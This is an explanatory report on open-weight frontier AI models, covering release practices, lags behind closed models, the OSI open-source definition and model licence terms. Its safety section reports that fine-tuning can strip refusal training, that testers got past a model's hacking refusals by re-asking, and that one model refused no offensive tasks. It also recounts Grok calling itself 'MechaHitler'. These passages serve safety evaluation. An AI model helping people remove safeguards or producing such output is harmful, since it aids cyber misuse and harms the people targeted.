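# Openness, licensing and staged release of frontier AI models, and why agreement on them is hard

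## Model weights, ways of giving access, and the parties to the dispute

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training material, and the final weights determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model's answers, or publish them for anyone to download. The choice is most contentious for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. Companies, governments and standards bodies disagree about whether such models should be downloadable, what terms should bind their users, and how access should widen over time.

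An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever terms come with it and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. How much a developer must publish for a model to count as "open source" is a separate dispute. A hosted, or closed, model stays on the developer's or a partner's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

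Many releases pass through more than one of these arrangements. Google gave partners access to its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling hosted access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Staged release means widening access in steps like these. Trusted access is a step that admits only vetted users, such as the defenders of critical software.

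### What a downloaded model allows

*What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a 2026 column on AI infrastructure, says the files for a model with hundreds of billions of weights can be as large as several hundred gigabytes. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, or 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, thinks people are very unlikely to run it on their own machines. They can still rent it, because hosting companies such as Together AI and Baseten run open-weight models on their servers and sell access. Customers can use these models through an interface much like a closed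 model's, but they can also switch hosts or run the model themselves.

People who run the weights privately send no data back to the developer and pay only for computing. Nobody can change the model they are using or take it away. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its interface in 2026, every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Some research also requires access to the weights, including part of the safety work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). But users cannot learn from the weights alone which texts the developer trained on, and without the training code and data an outsider cannot reproduce the model or properly audit its sources.

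### Fine-tuning, safeguards and distillation

A holder of the weights can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes so that it handles medical abbreviations. One common technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers that modify their effect. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* states that fine-tuning takes hours on a single high-end graphics chip, which is more realistic for models of moderate size than for one that needs a terabyte of memory. Some developers also sell fine-tuning on models they host, but they can inspect the training data and refuse the job.

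Fine-tuning can undo some safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are part of the weights, such as refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Others operate around the model: classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), account monitoring, and bans on users who break the rules. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains why publishing the weights affects the two kinds differently. Safeguards around the model depend on controlling access, so a developer cannot impose them on people who run their own copies. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. The developer also cannot recall a faulty release, whereas the operator of a hosted model can.

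In AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Neither result shows how well a determined effort at refusal training would withstand attempts to remove it, because the testers didn't have to remove any. Meta made some effort of this kind by giving Muse Spark Open extra safety training, because the model would run without the company's surrounding guardrails. It also advised users to add their own guardrails.

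Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model picks up part of the first one's ability at much lower cost. Companies routinely distill their own models. According to RedMonk, Google distilled its small Gemma models from Gemini, and Anthropic distilled Haiku from Opus. Distillation requires only a model's answers, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent it. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their hosted models in violation of the terms of service.

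### Two meanings of "licence"

The word "licence" has two meanings in this debate. The first is the set of terms under which a developer lets others use its weights. Some developers use a standard software licence such as Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. Others write their own, as Meta did with the limited commercial terms on Muse Spark Open. If a user breaks the terms, the developer can decide whether to sue. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, and if it doesn't, a licence that rests on copyright has no effect.

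In the second sense, a licence is a permit that a government may require before anyone exports, releases or gains access to a model. The state sets the conditions and the developer must comply. The two kinds of licence are independent. A company could commit an offence by publishing a model under Apache 2.0 without a required export licence, and a model with every government approval could still carry terms that forbid most businesses from using it.

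### Developers have moved in both directions

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. In 2019 it held back the weights of GPT-2, citing among other things the risk of spam and offensive output, and released them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. In August 2025 the company published gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, which the OECD's *AI openness* calls a significant shift for a firm that had championed the closed approach. OpenAI still sells access to closed, hosted models, including its strongest ones.

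Meta moved away from open weights and then partly returned to them. From Llama 2 in 2023 onward, its Llama models had made it the company people most associated with open weights. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark with no weights and no technical paper, having described the model as "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from Spark. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported that Glimmer came under Apache 2.0 and could run on one consumer graphics chip. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, days after Meta had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judges that Muse Spark Open is probably a retrained version of Muse Spark 1.2, although Meta had already reached version 1.3.

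So both companies now publish some models but not their best ones. The Chinese firms have changed too, mostly in their licence terms. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessor, K2. Alibaba, which had kept its top Qwen model closed, published a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and a large one under commercial restrictions.

Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in September 2026, 51% were "open in some fashion". The OECD found that more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight. Such counts treat a model that runs on a laptop the same as one that needs a data centre, and they are a poor guide to the frontier, where the best American models are all closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and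 one other American release of the same week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Nearly every argument about release is affected by how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. If the lag is years, publishing an open-weight model adds little to what the most capable systems can already do. A closed developer's precautions protect the public only until open-weight models catch up, so a lag of weeks would mean only weeks of protection. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months.

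In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared old and new models on a common scale, using a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model at that date scored 368.

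On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index that combines several tests of hacking and defence. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. The estimate is based on that score falling between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

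Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag on different dates. A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither model had changed. GLM-5.3 had been out since 18 August when Epoch made its estimate, so the model's age accounts for about two of the estimated six to seven months. Epoch also could not count Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 19 days after the estimate.

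Much of the remaining difference comes from which abilities are tested. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model matches a closed model from June at breaking into simulated company networks by itself. Measured to the day the weights came out, that is a lag of four to five months, whereas Raschka's general index gives 64 days for the same model on the same day. The comparison is rough, since it rests on three networks and one closed model, but it agrees with earlier results. In July AISI had estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end came from short, separate hacking tasks and the high end from long attacks on a simulated network. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found that GLM-5.2 probably had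 the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. For general ability, however, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, which is closer to Raschka's figure. The corresponding difference in score was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. If so, estimates that rely on public tests understate how far open-weight models lag. All of these methods also measure the gap from the day a closed model was released. As Raschka notes, laboratories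 may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the most capable systems in existence than any of these figures indicate.

The cybersecurity estimates, which can fairly be read as four to seven months, are more relevant to questions about misuse. The three-month figure better indicates how soon an ordinary user could replace a closed model with an open-weight one.

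### Who decides

Developers decide whether, when and on what terms to publish a model's weights. Regulators can require tests, reports or a government licence, and can forbid a release or a use within their territory. Standards bodies define terms such as "open source" and decide how to measure risks, but their decisions are not binding until a developer adopts them or a law refers to them.

Each of these groups is divided. In July 2026, after senior US officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed immediately, and Google and OpenAI signed a day later. Anthropic was not on the first list of signatories. Standards bodies are divided too. In mid-August the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, asked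 the Open Source Initiative to approve a licence written for AI models. The Initiative decides which licences count as open source. The discussion on its mailing list had passed 90 messages when RedMonk wrote that objections to the wording might still defeat the proposal.

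## What counts as an open model

In ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The author publishes the source code, which is the text programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A model has no single counterpart to source code. Its developer makes it from training data, several programs and a great deal of computing, and can publish or withhold each ingredient separately. Companies therefore apply the word "open" to very different releases.

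### The parts a developer can publish

Running downloaded weights requires inference code, the program that uses them to compute an answer from a user's input. This code reveals the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights. With the weights and this code, an outsider can fine-tune the model and study its internal workings.

The training code records how the developer turned data into weights, including the settings used. Outsiders can use it to check the developer's account or to repeat the procedure on other data. Researchers can search the training data for private, copyrighted or illegal material, and for the origin of a bias in the model's answers. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset for image generators. Outsiders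 could not have found them if the dataset had been secret. Even when a dataset is open, outsiders may not be able to tell how its contents were chosen, because developers often select them with filtering models that they do not publish.

Documentation, such as model cards and technical reports, describes what a model is for, how the developer built it and where it fails. Evaluation results show how the model performed on the developer's own tests. If the developer also releases the test questions and scoring code, other people can repeat the tests. A developer can publish all of this without releasing the model's weights.

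Nobel and colleagues count eight components, including some that most lists leave out: computing hardware, the applications through which people use a model, and the people who build it. They also count the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator adds to every user's message. Someone who has only the weights can't see when this prompt changes. In July 2025, the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

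Developers rarely publish all the parts together. Of ten leading models from 2024 and 2025 that Nobel and colleagues surveyed, six had downloadable weights, and all six came with inference code under a permissive licence. Only Nvidia's Nemotron 4 came with its training code and some of its training data. None of the ten came with continuing audit logs or performance records, which would show how a model behaves in use.

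### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It carries over four freedoms from free software: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To exercise these freedoms, people need the system in the "preferred form" for making modifications, a phrase from the OSI's older definition for software. For a machine-learning system, this form has three elements.

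- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a complete description of all the data, even data that the developer cannot share: where it came from, what it covers, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all publicly available data and all data obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get each.
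- **Code.** The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under licences the OSI has approved.
- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights and other configuration settings under terms the OSI has approved. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, appear only as an example of what a release might include.

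The code needs an approved licence, but the parameters need only approved "terms", because the copyright status of weights is unsettled. Developers may require people who modify the system to release their versions on the same terms. A developer that claims to offer only "open source weights" must still release the data information and the code with them.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires developers to share less data than some of the group's own explanations suggest. The group writes in its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that training data which anyone may legally copy and reshare "must be shared". The definition requires only a description of such data and a list of where to find it. A developer who links to a public dataset has met the written requirement and has no stated duty to supply a copy if the link later stops working. The difference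 has confused even specialists. The appendix to *Untangling AI Openness* mistakenly lists permissively licensed training data as a requirement of the definition.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before its release. Five passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and Google's T5. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both. The OSI calls these results a learning exercise, not certifications, and does not intend to review individual AI systems.

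### A pass mark or a scale

The test set by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has only two outcomes, pass and fail. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, defended this in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), calling open source a "binary gate threshold". Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have quite different licences, but both pass the test for software. The OSI also wanted a clear line because European lawmakers had written exemptions for open-source AI into the EU's AI Act while struggling to define the term.

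The OECD's 2025 primer for policymakers instead treats openness as a spectrum. It groups the parts of a model into code, documentation and data (including weights), and notes that a developer can open each part to a different degree. The primer describes terms such as "open-source AI" as imprecise, and a heading in the OECD's summary of it calls the label misleading. For practical reasons, the primer covers only open-weight models, so it does not work out how to compare releases that differ in their other parts.

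The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework lies between these approaches and sorts releases into classes by how complete they are. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the highest class, "Open Science", requires the code, the tooling, and either the training data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. James Landay, the institute's director, has adopted that class as the standard for a truly open model. The framework and the OSI's definition share roots, since a draft *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems* for open-source AI was based on the framework's 2024 paper. A release with weights and good documentation but no training code fails the OSI's test outright, but a system of classes can still record how complete it is.

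### Whether training data is source code

Most critics of the definition object to its treatment of data. They argue that training data is a model's source code and that a product is open source only if its maker publishes the source code, so a model is not open source if its developer withholds the training data. This argument is valid, so the OSI has to reject or weaken one of its premises.

The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that "the training data is the source code", because data is how a neural network gets programmed. On this view, training resembles compiling, which turns readable source code into a program a computer can run. The weights are like the compiled program, which is usable but nearly unreadable. One reader of Schneier's blog added that if a model released without its training data counted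 as open source, so would any free program distributed without its source code.

The Open Source Initiative replies that the comparison misdescribes how models are made. Programmers wrote the Linux kernel line by line, and anyone can reliably rebuild it from its source. A language model's behaviour emerges during training, and even the developers have trouble repeating a training run exactly. The OSI also argues that people who want to change a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, because fine-tuning, the usual method, starts from the weights. Volunteer groups that analysed existing systems for the OSI judged the code for training and data processing more important for modification than access to the data.

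This reply works for small changes, such as teaching a model a new task or tone. It is weaker when someone wants to remove the influence of a faulty source, because the dependable way to do that is to retrain without it. The OSI itself gives an example of such retraining, in which a third party removes the non-public data from a training set and trains a new model on the rest. The appeal to practice would also make the weights and some fine-tuning code sufficient, since that is the form people actually modify, yet the OSI insists that weights alone fall short. Its position must therefore rest partly on people's need to study a model, and for that purpose the data is better than a description of it.

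At a public session reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024), OSI board member Thierry Carrez argued that rebuilding a model is not a practical goal for open-source AI if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it. In the comments, one reader pointed out that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that these are the useful ones for learning how models work. Another recalled that few people had computers and compilers when free software began. Most users can't be expected to retrain a frontier model because of the cost, but that is a poor reason to let developers withhold data, since a university or a rival company may be able to afford the retraining.

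In ordinary software, programmers edit the source code, readers study it to learn why the program behaves as it does, and a compiler rebuilds the program from it. With a large model, by contrast, people usually edit the weights, study the data to learn what causes the model's behaviour, and need the data, the training code and a lot of computing power to rebuild it. Schneier's premise is therefore mostly right about studying and rebuilding a model, but mostly wrong about everyday modification.

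The other premise, that open source requires published source code, comes from the OSI's definition for software. The OSI responds that developers often cannot lawfully publish their training data. Patients may let a hospital train a model on their records but not publish them. EU copyright law permits training on some protected works but not redistributing them. What counts as public domain differs between countries, and a very large dataset will almost inevitably contain some copyrighted material by accident. The OSI does not want a model to lose its open-source status when such material is found.

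These obstacles are real and explain why a developer withholds data, but they do not justify calling the resulting model open source. If a software company builds a secret third-party component into its program, the program is not open source, even if a contract forbids the company to publish the component. Schneier accepts the OSI's point about medical and other sensitive data but proposes calling models trained on such data "open weights". That label would put a medical model with complete training code and a full description of its data in the same category as a model whose developer has published only the weights.

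The OSI's stronger argument is that if open-source models could train only on data that anyone may reshare, they would be confined to a tiny niche while closed competitors trained on everything else. Some models could still qualify under such a rule. In its 2025 report, the OSI praises OLMo for training entirely on open datasets and mentions EleutherAI's Common Pile, an open collection of training data. But probably no model near the frontier would qualify unless a leading developer changed its practice.

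### Who accepts the definition

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, published one of the sharpest objections. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) complains that the definition does not require developers to let the public reproduce their work. Kühn says the OSI compromised because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that the compromise gave influence to companies that stood to gain from the label. The OSI had moved more slowly with software, adopting its software definition at least twelve years after free programs came into wide use and basing it largely on guidelines that the Debian project had written independently.

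Kühn asked the OSI to reissue the document as recommendations and announced a campaign for a seat on its board to bring that about. Kühn thought that publicly available, freely licensed training data was the ideal but might not be the only way to respect users' rights, and that finding a sound boundary could take a decade. This is a reason not to fix a definition early, and it does not depend on Schneier's premise.

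Meta, which had called its Llama models open source without disclosing everything that went into them, objected from the opposite direction. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quoted a spokesperson's response to the OSI that "there is no single open source AI definition" and reported the spokesperson's argument that older definitions do not fit the complexity of current models. In a comment under Schneier's post, Maffulli accused critics of the OSI's definition of helping Meta to claim that its own definition was as good as anyone else's. Llama also conflicts with the OSI's definition because its licence limits commercial use. Pamela Chestek, another OSI board member, said at the 2024 session that a system with a commercial limitation is not open source, whatever its developer discloses about the data.

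The OSI has little power to enforce its view. It never secured a trademark on "open source", and it relies on developers to shame companies that misuse the term. In FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), two early critics of the OSI's AI definition said they had not changed their minds a year after its release. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition for software, observed that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI's authority and that misleading claims of openness had continued. Amanda Brock, who leads the British industry group OpenUK, would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights, using existing definitions where they fit. OpenUK now avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever it can.

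As of June 2026, the OSI had not revised version 1.0 of its definition. At the 2024 session a board member called that version stable but not permanent, and Chestek expected its requirements to change but not its principles. Kühn predicted that tightening the definition would be hard, because the OSI would have to withdraw the label from systems that already carried it. In June 2026 the OSI announced a two-year fellowship programme with Duke University (*Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*). Its workshops will examine the definition's effects and explore "potential updates or revisions".

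### Four models under the definitions

The table applies the OSI's definition and the framework's Open Science class to four models. Of these, the OSI's volunteers tested only OLMo, although they also tested an earlier version of Llama, which failed. The other verdicts come from comparing each release with the written requirements. The verdicts on Kimi K3 are less certain because they rest on Stanford HAI's description of it as an open-weight model, which does not cover its other parts.

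| Model | What the developer released | OSI definition | Open Science class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (AI2) | Weights, code and open training datasets | Passed the 2024 trial | Appears to qualify |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Weights, without the training data or training code | Fails on data information and code | Falls short |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Weights under a restricted licence and inference code under a permissive one; training data and training code withheld | Fails on data information, code and terms | Falls short |
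| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Weights, under a more restrictive licence than the earlier K2's | Very likely fails | Very likely falls short |

Critics and defenders of the OSI's definition would classify all four models the same way. OLMo qualifies even for people who insist on published data, and the other three fail whether or not a description of the data is enough. The dispute over training data affects only models whose developers release complete training code and a full description of data they cannot share. No frontier model is known to meet those conditions.

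A model's licence is a poor guide to whether the model is open. Half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla report carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that this does not mean they meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. An approved licence can make the weights free to use while the developer keeps the training code and data secret.

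### Whether one scale can serve several purposes

Which parts of a model matter most depends on why someone wants it to be open. Landay's main concern is science. A researcher who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot establish how the training texts shaped its cultural assumptions, or audit how fairly those texts represent different groups. Landay calls the release of weights alone "open distribution", and thinks American and Chinese developers mostly release no more than that. In Landay's view, if "open" means only "downloadable", users are switching from one group of closed laboratories to another.

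For competition, open weights matter more than open training data, because a start-up can build a product on a downloaded model without knowing what it was trained on. Yet open weights do not guarantee a competitive market. Nobel and colleagues describe how a company can give away its weights and still make customers depend on its cloud services, hosting platform or expertise in fine-tuning. They interpret Meta's early Llama releases partly as an attempt to use free models to reduce what rivals could earn by charging for access. Hardware can also limit competition, because users of an open model that runs only on a few companies' machines depend on those companies.

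Safety does not improve or worsen steadily as a developer opens more parts of a model. Published weights let outside researchers look for dangerous behaviour, but also let anyone remove the model's safeguards. Publishing a system prompt or records of failures helps outsiders spot problems without giving them the weights. Even this kind of disclosure can backfire, as in Nobel and colleagues' example of a fraud detection system whose published security tests show criminals how to evade it.

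The OSI deliberately left safety out of its definition because it regarded responsible use as a matter for separate discussion and regulation. The label is therefore of little help to a buyer worried about risk. At the 2024 session, an AI official from the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the older definition had helped in arguing for open-source software within government because it served as a kind of statement about risk. The official asked how the AI definition could do the same. Carrez answered that the OSI was ready to let the definition evolve, but that comparing AI systems with pure software was difficult. The definition also excludes any model whose licence forbids harmful uses, because users must be free to use the model for any purpose.

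These differences make a single ranking unreliable. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude models but not their weights, while OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but keeps the system prompts of its hosted GPT models private. System prompts are useful to an auditor and weights to a start-up, so anyone ranking Claude, gpt-oss and the hosted GPT models from closed to open must first decide whose needs count for more. Landay's standard avoids that choice by requiring the release of nearly everything, which serves science and probably competition. But this includes the weights, which nobody can recall once they are released, so the standard carries the full safety risk.

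Nobel and colleagues propose dropping the single scale and judging each component against a stated goal, an approach they call "differential openness". A regulator could not use this approach alone to decide which models should receive an exemption written for "open-source AI", and the OSI's pass mark is more useful for that. But it allows governments to ask for particular kinds of openness without requiring the release of weights. For example, a public agency buying an AI system could demand open documentation and interfaces that work with competitors' products, while the supplier kept the underlying model closed.

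## Licence terms attached to model weights

A developer that publishes weights must also decide what people may do with them. Some developers ask only that users keep a copyright notice, while others forbid commercial use without permission. Between these extremes, licences exclude particular purposes or companies. Two licences with the same monetary threshold can exclude different firms.

### What the licences restrict

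The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 both come from ordinary software and restrict very little. Under MIT, anyone may run, change, share and sell the material if they keep the copyright and permission notices with every copy. Apache 2.0 has a few more conditions, such as marking changed files, but does not limit who may use the material or why. In July 2025 Alibaba was using Apache 2.0 for its Qwen models and Z.ai was using MIT, according to Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*.

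Other licences forbid harmful uses. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let anyone use and share a model except for a list of banned purposes, and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same list on the next user. BLOOM carries terms of this kind, and would probably have passed the OSI's trial with a different licence.

The Llama licence binds users to a separate document, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids crime, fraud and malware, as well as military uses, espionage, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Users may not remove the model's safety measures, so someone who fine-tunes Llama 4 to stop it refusing requests breaks the terms even if no harm follows. The policy also gives people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, whatever they intend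 to do with them. They may still use products that others have built on these models.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) also excludes companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. They must ask Meta for a licence, which it can refuse. The clause dates from Llama 2, when Fortune (2023) interpreted it as a way to lock out rivals and noted that it fitted poorly with Meta's praise of open source. Meta counts users only for that one month, which for Llama 4 is March 2025, so a company's later growth or decline doesn't change whether it needs to ask.

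Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under a licence that excludes companies by revenue. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) bars anyone from using the model if their company or employer took in more than $20 million worldwide in the previous month. VentureBeat pointed out that this rules out even internal use. Read literally, it also stops an engineer at a large bank from trying Devstral 2 at home. The limit applies to modified versions too, including those that other people make. The licence is carelessly drafted, and refers to a "restriction in (b)" that does not exist. Companies above the limit can ask for a commercial licence or pay for Mistral's hosted version. Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Introducing* (2025), nevertheless describes Devstral 2 as "open-source and permissively licensed", which is true only of the smaller Devstral Small 2, published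 under Apache 2.0.

The Chinese company MiniMax (2026) bans all commercial use of its M2.7 model without prior written permission. The ban covers any use meant mainly for commercial gain, such as selling a service that relies on the model or running a fine-tuned version for a business. Personal projects and non-commercial research and teaching are free. An appendix bans certain uses for everyone, including any support for the military and spreading false information with intent to harm.

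### Moonshot's path from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot started near the permissive end in July 2025, when it published Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph. This required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Within days, Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked for opinions on the clause on the OSI's licence discussion list. "Badgeware" is software whose licence makes users show its maker's name or logo. Maffulli, writing in a personal capacity, reported that people on various forums already considered the clause incompatible with the open source definition. Moonshot kept the clause for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, changing only the name that users had to display.

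The licence that came with the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July 2026 has the same display rule and adds a rule for hosting businesses. Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to the model, such as through a programming interface (API), in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, settings or training data. A company that runs such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

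The threshold counts all the group's revenue, including revenue from unrelated products, so a cloud company with billions in sales would cross it as soon as it offered K3 to a customer. The blog Interconnected called the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause therefore requires nearly all hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot.

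Neither rule applies to internal use, provided that outsiders get no access to the model, its outputs or its abilities. Customers who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or through hosts it has certified are also exempt.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" and not "open source". Willison also found seven companies offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. The hosting rule therefore did not keep K3 off the market. The matching prices are consistent with a licence meant to stop large hosts from undercutting the company that paid for the training, but they are weak evidence of that purpose because hosting a model of this size is expensive for everyone. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the successor's release in November, and its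 download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, again lists a licence named after the model instead of a standard one.

### Three users under four licences

Suppose one firm has revenue of $25 million a year from reselling access to a model through an API, a second has revenue of $25 million a month from a product built with the model, and a university wants to use the model for research and teaching. None of the three is based in the European Union, had 700 million users in March 2025, or has other relevant revenue.

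| User | MIT | Kimi K3 | Llama 4 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller, $25 million a year | May sell access; keeps the notice | Must sign an agreement with Moonshot first | May sell access; displays "Built with Llama" and follows the use policy | Needs written permission first |
| Product maker, $25 million a month | May sell the product; keeps the notice | May sell the product; displays "Kimi K3" | May sell the product; displays "Built with Llama" and follows the use policy | Needs written permission first, then displays "Built with MiniMax M2.7" |
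| University | May use, change and share it; keeps the notice | May use, change and share it; keeps the notice | May use and change it under the use policy; displays "Built with Llama" if it shares the result | May use it for non-commercial research and teaching, within the banned purposes |

The product maker earns 12 times as much as the reseller, but only the reseller needs an agreement with Moonshot, because Moonshot's definition of a model service excludes products that use the model only inside particular features. If the product maker added an API that let customers send the model whatever they liked, it would need an agreement too. The reseller could avoid the requirement by passing its customers' requests to another host, because the definition also excludes services that only relay requests. The reseller doesn't have to display the name, because its $25 million a year is only about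 $2.1 million a month.

Devstral 2's licence reverses the result for the two firms. The reseller's monthly revenue is far below Mistral's limit, so it may sell access freely, whereas the product maker may not even test the model. Both licences set a threshold of $20 million, but Moonshot's is annual and applies to hosts, while Mistral's is monthly and applies to everyone. Mistral's rule could also exclude a large university, because it includes the revenue of a user's employer, and many research universities take in more than $20 million a month.

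The university's rights under the other licences depend on how it uses the model. A laboratory with a military contract could not use Llama 4 or M2.7 for that work, and a professor who used M2.7 in a paid consulting job would need MiniMax's permission. The Kimi K3 licence would allow both uses.

### Whether use restrictions reduce misuse

The case for banning harmful uses in a licence assumes that the terms bind whoever holds the weights, that somebody notices when a user breaks them, and that the developer has a remedy that stops the misuse or deters others. If all three conditions hold, a ban should prevent some harm with almost no burden on the developer.

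The legal basis for these licences is uncertain because, as RedMonk notes, it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all. The main reason for doubt is that copyright generally protects what people create, and a developer's engineers choose the data and the training method but not the values of the weights.

A developer can try to rely on contract law instead. Meta's licence treats anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or shares the model, as having agreed to its terms. This gives Meta a claim against a company that downloads Llama from Meta's website and breaks the terms. The claim is much weaker against someone who got a copy from a file-sharing site and never saw the terms, because contracts normally bind only the people who make them. Copyright would apply to that person too, so the unsettled question of whether it protects model weights matters a great deal for files that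 anyone can copy.

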